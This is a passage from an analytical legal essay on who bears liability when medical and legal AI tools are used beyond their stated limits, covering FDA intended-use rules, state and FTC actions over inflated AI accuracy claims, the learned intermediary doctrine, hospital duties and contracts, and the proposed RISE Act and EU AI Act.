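These figures do not measure the rate of off-label promotion, because Clark and colleagues checked whether a company called its product AI, not whether it claimed a new clinical use. A summary can also omit the term even when the FDA knew how the software worked. Some mismatches may exist only because "AI" is a fashionable marketing term.

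One of their examples does raise a question about clinical claims. According to its clearance summary, the NovaGuide 2 ultrasound system helps measure and display blood flow in the brain, alongside standard practice. Its maker advertised that it captures this information "to identify brain illnesses and diseases". A doctor could reasonably take that to mean the system detects disease. The maker could reply that doctors measure blood flow to identify disease.

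AI companies may also have little evidence to share with doctors. Of 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025, researchers had tested only three for their effect on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

### One error in 100,000

State consumer law can apply to an AI vendor even if its product is not a medical device. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sells generative AI that summarises hospital patients' records and drafts clinical notes. It told customers that the product did this "for your doctors and nurses…so they don't have to", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. It also advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, a claim that the AI almost never made seriously false statements.

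At least four Texas hospitals used the product. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and alleged that Pieces' figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces settled in September 2024 without paying anything. Under the settlement, it must explain how it calculates such figures or hire an independent auditor to check them, according to Fox, in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. For up to five years, it must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations, and about misuses that make errors or harm more likely. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stands by its hallucination rate.

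No court decided who was right, but a rate that low is very hard to prove. To be 95 percent confident that severe errors occur in fewer than one in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe errors. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for this check, but reviewing even a small share of them would have taken clinicians a great deal of time.

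The settlement requires Pieces to disclose some limits that other AI vendors need not publish. It also shows that states can act without new AI laws, as Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* points out.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising nationally, has taken a similar approach. In February 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

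In another 2025 case, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC cited a test on general writing in which the detector was right only 53 percent of the time, and said the company had developed the underlying model for academic text. Workado had in effect advertised a result from one setting to customers in another. Professionals who rely on published AI scores commonly run the risk that the scores come from a setting different from their own.

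### Benchmarks and disclaimers

Vendors of general-purpose AI often publish scores on medical and legal tests while telling users not to rely on the system as a doctor or lawyer. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it said the model had scored in about the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam. In 2025 it introduced GPT-5 as its best model yet for health questions and added that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional.

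Suppose a vendor advertises to hospitals that its chatbot beats physicians at difficult diagnoses, but its terms forbid relying on it for diagnosis. Under the FDA's rule, a court would probably accept the advertisement as evidence that the vendor intends the chatbot for diagnosis. The terms would be evidence too, but they would carry little weight if the vendor's sales depended on the advertised claim.

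A bare score is weaker evidence. A vendor that lists a medical exam result in a research paper, alongside results in mathematics and coding, is mainly describing the model's general ability. A vendor that puts the same score on a page inviting hospitals to buy the product comes much closer to proposing a use. OpenAI's remark about health questions falls between the two, because OpenAI recommends the model for a subject without claiming that it can diagnose anyone.

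A chatbot vendor could face worse consequences than a drug maker. Caronia was promoting a drug that the FDA had already approved for at least one use. If a chatbot's advertisements make it a medical device, the vendor may be selling an unauthorised device, which *Caronia* does not protect. Chin distinguished an earlier case, *Whitaker v. Thompson*, in which another appeals court held that labels claiming an unapproved product treats disease have no free-speech protection, because selling the product with those claims is illegal.

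A vendor could still argue that its chatbot falls within the exemption for software that supports clinicians' decisions, but its marketing would matter too. If a vendor promised that its AI would make diagnoses so that doctors didn't have to, it could hardly claim that the software only supports their decisions.

Under the 2021 rule, a vendor's product does not acquire a new intended use just because the vendor's records show that doctors ask it for diagnoses. But if the vendor used those records to design a diagnostic feature and sell it to hospitals, the FDA could also consider the design and the sales pitch.

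Legal AI has no equivalent of misbranding, because no agency approves such products for particular tasks. A customer or regulator challenging OpenAI's bar exam claim would have to show that it was false, unsupported or misleading. The order against DoNotPay does not show that advertising an exam score is deceptive, because DoNotPay claimed to replace a lawyer.

### The vendors' reply

Vendors can answer that a test result is truthful information that professionals need. Doctors and lawyers will use general-purpose models anyway, and knowing the scores helps them choose and check those models. A disclaimer doesn't have to contradict the score, since a model can do very well on written cases and still be untested on patients. Chin's opinion supports this reply, because he thought doctors could judge truthful information and that keeping it from them could lead to worse treatment.

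The reply is convincing if the vendor publishes the whole result, including the test conditions and the kinds of question the model got wrong. It is much less convincing if the vendor advertises a single flattering number, because few doctors know whether the benchmark's cases resemble their own patients or whether the model had seen the questions during training.

Judge Engelmayer's compromise would suit AI well. He let Amarin report that its drug lowered triglycerides in the ANCHOR trial, provided it also told doctors that the drug had not been shown to prevent heart attacks and that similar drugs had disappointing results. Medical benchmarks leave a similar gap, because they measure answers to written questions rather than effects on patients. An AI vendor could report its benchmark score, state next to it that nobody has tested the model's effect on patients, and cite any studies in which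 similar models did well in tests but failed in clinics.

The vendor would also have to keep the claim up to date, as Engelmayer required of Amarin. Vendors replace their models often, so a hospital that buys one based on last year's score may be using a version that nobody has scored.

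## What do the vendor and the hospital owe when the limits are ignored?

When a doctor goes beyond a product's limits and harms a patient, the patient can sue the maker and the hospital as well as the doctor. In most American courts, a maker that has properly warned the doctor owes the patient no separate warning. It can lose that protection if it withheld what it knew, and in Washington State it must also warn the hospital that bought the product. The hospital has its own duty to choose safe equipment and to decide which staff may use it. Courts developed these rules for drugs, devices and surgeons and have barely begun to apply them to AI.

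### Why makers warn doctors and not patients

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. According to Reed Smith's *The Learned Intermediary Rule*, the doctrine has support in every state, and the highest court or the legislature has adopted it in 37. Reed Smith is a law firm that defends drug and device makers, so it favours the doctrine, but readers can easily check its count.

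Courts give two main reasons for excusing drug makers from warning patients directly. A maker writes one warning for everybody, while a doctor knows the patient's history and can explain which risks matter to her. Patients may also misjudge a technical warning. Kentucky's highest court worried that someone who read about scores of possible side effects, however rare, might refuse a treatment she needed. Many courts have used similar reasoning to excuse pharmacists from warning patients. Reed Smith adds that, because the FDA restricts what makers may say about off-label use, a maker's leaflet could cover only the approved uses and might contradict what the doctor had told the patient.

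Under the doctrine, the maker still has a duty to warn the doctor. Whether that duty extends to a use the label doesn't list may depend on what the maker knew and did.

### Upjohn and the eye injections

In 1959 the FDA approved Depo-Medrol, a steroid made by Upjohn, for injection into muscles, joints and lesions. Two eye doctors soon asked to try injecting it near the eye. The Illinois Appellate Court described what followed in *Proctor v. Davis* (1997). Upjohn sent both doctors vials without mentioning that nobody had tested this use on animals, and gave one of them $3,000. That doctor published an article on the drug in 1961 but left out his animal experiments, whose results he had privately called "very unsatisfactory". Upjohn ordered 2,500 reprints for its sales operation. An Upjohn doctor called another physician's case reports "almost worthless", then sent that physician more of the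 drug.

In 1965 two Upjohn employees recommended that the company consider seeking FDA approval for the eye injections. Getting approval would probably have required animal tests. Upjohn decided against it and left any further action to its marketing staff. Eye doctors came to use the injections routinely, but the label had no information about them.

Meyer Proctor had uveitis, an inflammation of the eye that can cause blindness. In August 1983 his doctor, Michael Davis, injected Depo-Medrol near each eye, and Proctor's sight improved almost to normal. When the left eye worsened in November, Davis repeated the injection. He had given more than 1,600 of these injections without piercing an eye, but this time he pierced Proctor's. The drug dissolves very slowly and stayed in the eye for about two weeks until surgeons removed it. They could not save the retina, and Proctor lost the eye the following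 April.

The jury cleared Davis. Every eye specialist at the trial had endorsed Davis's choice of treatment. The jury ordered Upjohn to pay Proctor about $3 million in compensation and $124.6 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $35 million, and the appeals court cut them to $6.1 million. The appeals court had ruled twice before, for Proctor in 1994 and for Upjohn in 1995. The state's supreme court threw out the second ruling because one of the judges had retired before the ruling took effect.

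In 1997 the appeals court upheld the verdict by two votes to one. It held that doctors whom a maker has not sufficiently warned "cannot be considered 'learned intermediaries'". Upjohn knew that the drug was toxic in the eye and very hard to remove, but had not told doctors. Upjohn could not argue that doctors should have read the medical literature, since it had helped produce some of the misleading articles. The package insert already warned against injecting the drug into the spinal canal, so Upjohn could have added a line about the eye.

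Justice DiVito, who dissented, called the injury a needle accident that no warning would have prevented. Articles published in 1969, 1974 and 1981 had described patients who lost their sight after such accidents, and Davis admitted knowing that the drug could blind a patient if it entered the eye. Davis also testified that he would not have given the injection had he known how hard the drug was to remove. DiVito did not believe that knowing this would have changed Davis's decision. His skepticism is reasonable, because Davis already knew about the worst outcome and had good reason to think it very unlikely.

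The jury also never heard that Upjohn had tried to change the label. In 1980, Upjohn proposed to list blindness among the reactions reported after unapproved injections. In September 1983, two months before Proctor's injury, the FDA told the company to keep the current wording for the time being but to revise the label if important new information emerged.

An AI vendor would be in much the same position as Upjohn if it gave doctors free access for an untested use, paid them to write up their successes and kept quiet about the failures. The law is less clear if the vendor only knows that doctors use its model this way. But the Illinois court based the duty to warn on unequal knowledge, and a vendor that stores millions of conversations may know far more than any doctor about how its model fails. In an unpublished order, the Illinois Appellate Court (2020) also refused to apply the doctrine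 where the doctor had been misled about an eye device's testing and suitability.

### A product that needs no prescription

A June 2026 decision about baby formula suggests that a vendor of general-purpose AI may be able to rely on the doctrine even though its product is not a prescription product. Jasmine Watson's son was born more than two months early and lived for 25 days, all of them in intensive care. His doctors ordered a cow's-milk formula for premature babies, and he developed a fatal intestinal disease. A jury awarded Watson $60 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reckitt's Mead Johnson Granted New Trial Over Baby Formula Death* (2026).

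In *Watson v. Mead Johnson & Company, LLC* (2026), the Illinois Appellate Court ordered a new trial, mainly because the jury should have considered whether the maker of an infant formula had warned the doctors, rather than whether it had warned the mother. Yeary (2026), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, believes this is the first appellate ruling on the question. The court thought the way the hospital used this formula mattered more than the fact that it is a food parents can in principle buy online. No baby in the unit could receive it without a doctor's order, and the doctors had considered this baby's age, weight and illnesses, along with the alternatives.

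Under this reasoning, a chatbot's vendor could meet its duty by warning the doctor, provided the doctor weighs the chatbot's answer and makes a decision about the particular patient. The argument would fail if the patient asked the chatbot herself, and it would be weak if the doctor simply copied the answer.

### The robot and the surgeon's first solo case

In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court considered a different gap, in which the maker had warned the surgeon but perhaps not the hospital. The product, the da Vinci surgical robot, was not AI, since the surgeon controls its instruments remotely throughout. The surgeon ignored the maker's warnings but was not plainly operating off-label, because the FDA had cleared the robot for prostate removal in 2001.

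Harrison Medical Center bought a da Vinci surgical robot and decided which of its surgeons could use it. Experts testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 operations to become confident with the robot. Intuitive, the maker, required two supervised operations as part of its training, and Harrison let surgeons operate alone after those two. Of two other hospitals in the state, one required three supervised operations and the other required four.

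Intuitive recommended simple cases for a surgeon's first unsupervised operations. It advised against removing the prostate from patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, or with previous lower abdominal surgery. It also warned that the patient should be tilted steeply, head down.

Scott Bildsten had removed 80 to 100 prostates by open surgery. On 9 September 2008 he performed his first unsupervised operation with the robot, on Fred Taylor, who had prostate cancer. Taylor weighed 280 pounds, had a body mass index of 39, and had already had three operations on his lower abdomen. Because of Taylor's weight, Bildsten did not put him in the steep tilt. Bildsten later acknowledged that he had known Taylor "was not an optimal candidate".

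During the operation, Bildsten found a tear in the wall of Taylor's rectum. He switched to open surgery, and a colleague repaired the tear. Taylor's lungs and kidneys failed for a time. He was left incontinent, needed a colostomy bag and could no longer walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

Taylor sued, and his wife Josette continued the case after he died. Bildsten and his medical partner settled before trial, as did their practice and Harrison, which left Intuitive as the only defendant. One of Intuitive's own experts told the jury that Bildsten had been negligent. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten, and cleared the company.

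In February 2017 the Washington Supreme Court set aside the verdict and ordered a new trial, because the trial judge should have told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn Harrison. A state statute requires adequate warnings "with the product", and Harrison had bought the robot. The court added that Washington hospitals owe patients a duty to ensure that medical staff are competent, and that Harrison could not set sensible rules for using the robot without knowing its risks. It pointed out that an aircraft maker does not give the manual only to the pilots. The learned intermediary doctrine did not excuse Intuitive from warning the hospital, because a surgeon's job is to pass warnings on to patients, not to hospitals.

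The court also held that a new jury should apply strict liability, under which a maker can be liable for inadequate warnings even if it was not careless. But it let the judge tell jurors that Bildsten's negligence might be a superseding cause, one that breaks the link between the maker's conduct and the injury. Intuitive could therefore have won even if it had failed to warn Harrison.

### Would warning the hospital have helped?

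Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive had to warn Harrison, but she dissented because, in her view, only Harrison could sue over a failure to warn. Josette Taylor had already settled with the hospital over its decision to let Bildsten operate, and Madsen thought Taylor was now trying to recover from Intuitive for the same wrong.

Lawyers for manufacturers were harsher. In *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn* (2017), Miller complains that the six justices in the majority never explained how a warning to the hospital could have helped Taylor. He argues that hospitals approve surgeons based on their training and experience and do not decide whether a particular patient should have a particular operation. The state's hospital association had made a similar point in support of Intuitive. Morrison Foerster's *Expanding Duties and Eroding Protections for Medical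 Device Manufacturers* (2017) calls the decision an outlier that courts elsewhere are unlikely to follow.

Miller is right that a hospital can't second-guess every operation, but it can set general conditions. Harrison could have required supervision for a surgeon's first ten patients with a body mass index over 30, which would have covered Taylor. Madsen's objection is harder to answer, because it is unusual for one person to recover damages for a company's failure to warn someone else. But hospitals need the warning largely to protect patients, and a duty only the hospital could enforce would do little for a patient whose hospital never complained.

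### Who must receive an AI system's limits?

*Taylor* interprets one state's statute, so other states' courts need not follow it, and Washington's courts would still have to decide whether AI software is a product the statute covers. But its reasoning fits AI that a hospital buys for its staff. The surgeon in *Taylor* had the robot's manual, though the hospital may not have. With AI, the doctor may well be the one who lacks the information, because the vendor sends its documents to the purchasing or IT department and the doctor sees only an alert on a screen. A vendor should not be able to defend itself by saying it warned the hospital if the vendor had good reason to think the limits never reached the people making decisions.

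Companies that sell federally certified patient-record systems already have to supply a model card for predictive AI tools. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) lists nine categories of required information, including external validation and "cautioned out-of-scope use", which is close to a contraindication. The California Attorney General (2026) compares these cards to nutrition labels. As of August 2026, however, ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, was proposing to drop the requirement (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). It says its proposals would reduce burdens on developers and providers. The Regulatory Review article instead proposes making the cards machine-readable so that a hospital's software could use them. Without the rule, a hospital would have to negotiate for the same information.

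### Who may use the tool, and on which patients?

In *Taylor* the hospital's main safeguard was credentialing, the process of deciding what each doctor may do there. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from an American surgeons' society, propose credentials for particular AI tools. They argue that surgeons improve with a robot mainly through practice, but that with AI it matters more to know how the tool tends to fail, what its limits are and when to overrule it. They also want each hospital to keep a list of approved AI tools, as it does for drugs, and to have staff monitor how doctors use them, much as hospital pharmacists do with medicines.

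They go further and suggest that surgeons who don't tell patients they lack certification for an AI tool could breach informed consent, even if they operated competently. Holding surgeons to that standard would be unfair until the profession had agreed on a worthwhile certificate.

A hospital can credential doctors only for tools it controls. If a doctor consults ChatGPT on her own phone, the hospital has bought nothing, so the vendor has no duty under *Taylor* to warn it. The hospital may still have to pay for her mistakes under vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for its employees' negligence. Some courts extend this to doctors who are not employees, especially in emergency departments, where patients choose the hospital but not the doctor.

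A hospital can also be negligent in choosing a tool that doesn't suit its patients. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (Maliha and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of software that recommends treatment for high blood pressure and was trained on data from mostly young, healthy people. Guidelines suggest that some older patients should start treatment at a higher reading. A hospital with mainly elderly patients that used the software unchanged could be liable for the resulting injuries, because the advice would be wrong for most of its patients. The hospital may be better placed to notice this than a doctor who sees one odd recommendation at a time, because it knows the ages of all its patients.

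Part of the hospital's duty is therefore to compare the vendor's test population with its own patients, and to test the tool locally or switch it off for groups that differ. In the invented case of the 15-year-old with a stroke, the hospital, not the emergency doctor, was best placed to notice that its adult tool was reading children's scans. Hashimoto and colleagues add that a hospital should keep monitoring a tool after buying it and withdraw it if it performs badly. They accept that many hospitals lack the money and expertise for this and will need help from specialty societies and insurers.

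Patients may find the hospital easier to sue than the vendor. Product liability law developed for physical goods, and American courts have been reluctant to apply it to software. Maliha and colleagues mention a patient who lost a case against a surgical robot's maker because he could not show how its error messages and failure had injured him. In another case, a court upheld damages against a developer whose software had made a catheter keep burning heart tissue. The RISE Act, a bill in Congress, would change vendors' liability, as would new EU law. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* warns that hospitals could also one day be liable for not adopting AI that improves care.

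### Contracts that move the loss

A vendor can use its contract to pass much of the cost of an injury on to the hospital. It may disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, which Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* says most AI vendors do. It may also ask the hospital for an indemnity, a promise to cover the vendor's losses.

Suppose a jury awards a patient $2 million and holds the vendor 60 percent responsible and the hospital 40 percent. The vendor owes $1.2 million and the hospital $800,000. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor, the hospital pays the whole $2 million. If the vendor has agreed to indemnify the hospital, the vendor pays it all, assuming it has the money or insurance. The patient did not sign the indemnity agreement, so it doesn't normally reduce what she can claim, but it affects who has a financial reason to prevent the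 next injury.

If a vendor's indemnity covers only use "in accordance with the documentation", it does not protect the hospital when a doctor goes beyond the vendor's stated limits. A very broad limit can leave the indemnity covering almost nothing. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a 2026 review of official advice on AI note-taking tools, reports that Ontario's guidance tells buyers to be cautious if a vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", because healthcare usually is one. OpenAI's warning about Whisper has the same problem, so a hospital that bought a product built on Whisper would want to know whether its supplier had repeated that warning in the contract.

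Hospitals can bargain with vendors over liability. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Michelle Mello points out that many vendors are eager to sell, often in return for patient data. She advises hospitals to make developers accept a fair share of liability and to negotiate away disclaimers that shift it to users. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) also recommends strong indemnities, although ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* predicts that vendors will resist broad ones. A large hospital system will probably get better terms than a rural clinic, which is also less able to test the tool itself.

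Non-financial contract terms are also worth negotiating. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, published in November 2026, says contracts should require vendors to give notice of changes that affect performance or authorised use, and to share test results for different patient groups. They should also let the hospital pause the tool or return to an earlier version. These terms may do more for patients than an indemnity, because they help the hospital prevent injuries.

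### How clinicians would divide the responsibility

All of this assumes that a doctor stands between the AI and the patient. In a pilot programme in Utah, an AI system processes prescription renewals for 192 drugs. If no doctor reviews a prescription, the vendor has no learned intermediary to warn. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs how they would assign responsibility when such a system harms someone. Three quarters were physicians and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Most worked in a single university hospital system, and 86 percent already used AI at work.

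In each of four scenarios, an AI system issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. The system's confidence in its choice was either low or high, and it either acted alone or referred the case to a clinician, who agreed and recorded why. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the hospital or health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 (none) to 5.

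On average, they gave the three organisations more responsibility than the two individuals in every scenario. The gap was least certain when the clinician had approved the prescription even though the AI had reported low confidence. When the AI had acted alone, the company's responsibility rating was 0.29 points higher if the AI's confidence was high rather than low. In the referred cases, the clinician's rating was 0.16 points lower when the AI had been confident.

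These averages don't show that clinicians would mostly blame companies and hospitals rather than themselves. The patient always received the lowest rating, even though respondents were told the patient had consented, and this lowers the average for individuals. According to the caption of the study's chart, organisations scored higher except when the AI referred the case, which suggests that the reviewing clinician was then rated at least as responsible as some organisations. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept liability if they can see the AI's uncertainty and make the decision. But respondents were rating an imaginary colleague, and in their written comments some were much less willing to accept it. One wrote that if clinicians were responsible at all, "then I would never want to use AI".

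Clinicians also have a stake in the answer, and it does not bind courts or insurers. Their ratings still fit the reasoning behind the learned intermediary doctrine, since a clinician who has the relevant information and makes the decision bears more of the responsibility for it.

None of the scenarios involved a use that the vendor had warned against, but another question covered a similar situation. Respondents chose what an AI system should display when it was uncertain about a drug because its training data contained few patients like the current one. Forty-seven percent wanted only the patient's clinical data, with no recommendation. Only 15 percent wanted this when the uncertainty came from evidence that did not favour any one drug. Many clinicians would apparently prefer a tool that gives no recommendation beyond its limits to one that gives an answer and leaves them to remember the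 warning.

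## Should publishing the limits free a vendor from liability?

An AI vendor can cite its system's published limits in its defence in an American court, but publishing them doesn't make the vendor immune from lawsuits. The RISE Act, a bill in the US Senate, would grant vendors immunity if they publish the limits and the user is a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional, who would remain liable. Under European law, by contrast, a company can't avoid liability for an unsafe product just by listing its faults.

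### What the RISE Act would require

The full text is in the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced that June. The bill appears to have made no progress since. It had no co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), and Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "Introduced" in August 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

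Under the bill, a developer is immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. Learned professionals have specialised training and a licence, owe their clients a duty of care, and exercise "independent professional judgment" when they use tools. Doctors and lawyers clearly qualify. Police officers who run facial recognition searches probably don't, because they have no clients. A developer also gets no immunity if a patient consults a chatbot directly.

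The phrase about independent judgment could lead to disputes. A patient whose doctor copied a dose from a chatbot could argue that the doctor exercised no judgment, so the vendor has no immunity. The vendor would answer that the phrase describes the profession, not a doctor's conduct in a particular case. If the patient is right, vendors lose their immunity when professionals are careless, which is probably when they need it most.

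To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before deployment and give professionals a third:

- The model card describes the sources of the training data, how the developer evaluated the product and with what results, its intended uses, its limitations and its safeguards. It must be at least as rigorous as the cards of the developer's peers.
- The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. These include the hidden text that the model receives before a user's question, and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training. The developer may redact only trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.
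- "Clear and conspicuous" documentation tells professionals about the product's known limitations, its failure modes and its appropriate domains of use.

A company that sells a product under its own name counts as a developer even if another company built the model. Nabla, for example, would need its own documents for its transcription tool, whatever OpenAI had published about Whisper.

No agency would check any of these documents, so a court would examine them only after someone had sued. The standard for the model card is also weak if the whole industry tests too little. The third document need only cover "known" limitations, so a vendor that has never tested its model on children has no known failures in children to report.

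A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material failure. Suppose a vendor learns on 1 March that its model confuses two drugs with similar names. If the mistake harms a patient on 20 March, the vendor is still immune, unless its silence was reckless. If the vendor has published nothing by 31 March and a patient is harmed in April, the vendor loses its immunity, but only if the missing update caused the harm. A vendor could defend itself by showing that the doctor never read the documents, an argument much like Justice DiVito's in the Depo-Medrol case.

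The immunity covers ordinary carelessness but not recklessness or willful misconduct, and patients could still bring state-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The bill defines an error partly as bad output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", so a vendor could be immune for harm that it should have foreseen.

### When a doctor goes beyond the documented domains

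Developers must describe the appropriate domains of use, but the bill does not expressly make their immunity depend on whether the professional stays within them. The immunity might therefore also cover use beyond the stated limits.

The immunity probably covers any professional use. None of the bill's detailed conditions concerns the domain in which the professional used the product. One exception preserves claims based on "conduct outside the scope of professional use", and a patient could argue that this includes use outside the documented domains. But the phrase more naturally refers to personal use, such as a doctor planning a holiday with a chatbot. A paediatrician who uses the product to work out a child's dose is doing professional work, even if the vendor advised against that use.

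The patient can make a better argument from the sponsor's explanation. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis' office complains that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools "responsibly" and "in their areas of expertise". If Congress meant to protect vendors in those cases, a court might hesitate to protect them in others.

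Suppose a vendor's documentation says its model is suitable for adult medicine but that nobody has tested it on doses for children. A paediatrician asks the model for a four-year-old's dose anyway and doesn't check the answer, and the child receives ten times the correct amount.

If the immunity covers any professional use, the parents can recover from the vendor only by proving recklessness or one of the other exceptions. They would sue the paediatrician, and the vendor's documentation would be strong evidence against her, because it shows she was told about this particular gap. If the immunity covers only the documented domains, the parents can sue the vendor too, but they still have to prove an ordinary claim. The vendor would reply that it had warned the doctor, which is often a sufficient defence under the learned intermediary doctrine.

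The choice between the two readings therefore matters most when the vendor's warning was vague, or when the vendor knew more than it disclosed.

Immunity also affects how much the family receives. Suppose the vendor's share of a $2 million award would be $1.2 million, as in the earlier indemnity example. If the vendor is immune, some states might make the paediatrician pay the whole award. Others might hold her to her own $800,000, and the family would lose the rest. The bill has no provision on this.

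The immunity could also hurt hospitals. It applies to "any claim arising under State law against a developer for an error", and a contract claim arises under state law, so a vendor might try to use the immunity to escape an indemnity it had agreed to. The hospital would answer that it was suing over a broken promise, not an error. It ought to win, but a clearer bill would prevent the dispute.

Each reading also gives vendors a bad incentive. If the immunity covers any professional use, a vendor can call only a few safe tasks appropriate and sell the product for many more without losing legal protection. If it covers only the documented domains, the vendor has a reason to list as many as it can without knowingly misrepresenting the product. Congress could avoid both problems by limiting the immunity to domains that the vendor has listed and tested.

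### Disclosure in return for certainty

The best argument for the RISE Act is that vendors now have a reason not to disclose their products' weaknesses, since a patient injured later could use a published failure as evidence against them. Under the bill, publishing would earn vendors protection from liability. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) calls the bill the first to pair a conditional liability shield with a duty to publish details of a model's training and specifications.

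Lummis's office adds that differences between state liability rules create uncertainty, which discourages investment in AI for professionals. It also denies that the immunity is "blanket", since vendors have to earn it and professionals remain responsible for their advice. Doctors and lawyers already have to understand the tools they use, and the bill would give them more information about them. Unlike the vendor, a doctor can also see the patient.

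Much of this is persuasive, but vendors already publish model cards without any immunity. Most of the new information would be in the model specification and the documentation for professionals. A doctor could learn a lot from a good list of failure modes. She would probably have less use for the instructions given to people who rated the model's answers, though researchers could use them.

The vendor's protection from liability may also be less certain than it looks. Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known and serious risk. If a vendor documents a dangerous failure and keeps selling the product, a patient's lawyer can use that record to prove the vendor knew about it. Candid vendors would be easier to accuse of recklessness than vendors that had tested little, unless courts treated disclosure as a defense.

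### The doctor as a "liability sponge"

The main objection is that the bill shifts losses from the vendor to people who can't find or fix the errors that cause them. A vendor can test a model on thousands of cases and correct a fault for every user, while a doctor can only check one answer at a time. A vendor that becomes immune from liability by documenting a failure has less financial reason to repair it.

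The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, makes a similar complaint about contracts in its *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026). It argues that the leading developers already use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms with "little ability to test or fix the underlying model", and that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. The RISE Act would also move liability away from developers, but by statute, and it would make some of that evidence public.

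Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, describe how a doctor can be in charge on paper only. They imagine a clinic that buys a system for detecting sepsis or planning cancer treatment. Studies suggest the system does better than humans, so the clinic asks doctors only to review its output, and gives each of them more patients because reviewing is quicker. The doctors soon have too little time to do anything but agree. If the system makes a mistake, the doctor who approved its output becomes a "liability sponge", Elish and Hwang's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's errors.

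Better documentation wouldn't help much in that clinic. A doctor with two minutes per patient can't consult a list of failure modes, and her employer chose the system and set the pace. The objection is weaker when a professional freely picks a chatbot, has time to check its answer and ignores a specific warning. It is fair for her to bear most of the loss then, because she had both the information and the choice.

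### What drug and device makers get for a reviewed label

Drug and device makers have to satisfy a regulator before they get any comparable protection, and many don't get it even then.

The closest comparison is *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Charles Riegel's doctor used a balloon catheter on his blocked coronary artery, although the label advised against using it in arteries like his. The doctor inflated it to ten atmospheres, above the label's maximum of eight, and it burst. The US Supreme Court held that federal law barred the Riegels' claims against the maker over the device's safety, because the FDA had put the catheter through premarket approval, its most demanding review for devices. The Court noted that the agency spends an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application.

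Medtronic kept its protection even though the doctor had gone beyond the label. An AI vendor probably would too under the RISE Act. But the FDA had examined both the catheter and its label before it was sold. The protection generally doesn't extend to devices that reach the market through the quicker 510(k) route, which nearly all AI devices have used.

Makers of brand-name drugs get less protection from liability. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a musician's verdict against a drug company after an injection of its drug led to the loss of her arm, even though the FDA had approved the drug's warnings. Even under the learned intermediary doctrine, a court decides whether the maker's warning was adequate.

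The RISE Act would therefore give the vendor of an unreviewed chatbot more protection than a drug maker gets after years of trials. Its supporters could fairly reply that an FDA-style review would take too long for models that vendors replace every few months, but that doesn't explain why nobody should check the documents. Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies suggests a cheaper method, in which an independent auditor checks the vendor's figures.

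### Europe: follow the instructions

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from deployers, which use them at work. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must take measures to ensure they follow the provider's instructions for use. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale.

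American law protects doctors' freedom to use a device off-label, but the AI Act seems to make some off-label use of AI a breach of regulation. If the instructions for a stroke tool restricted it to adults, a European hospital that used it on a 15-year-old would appear to break Article 26. If the instructions only reported that the maker had tested the tool on adults, the hospital could more easily argue that it had complied.

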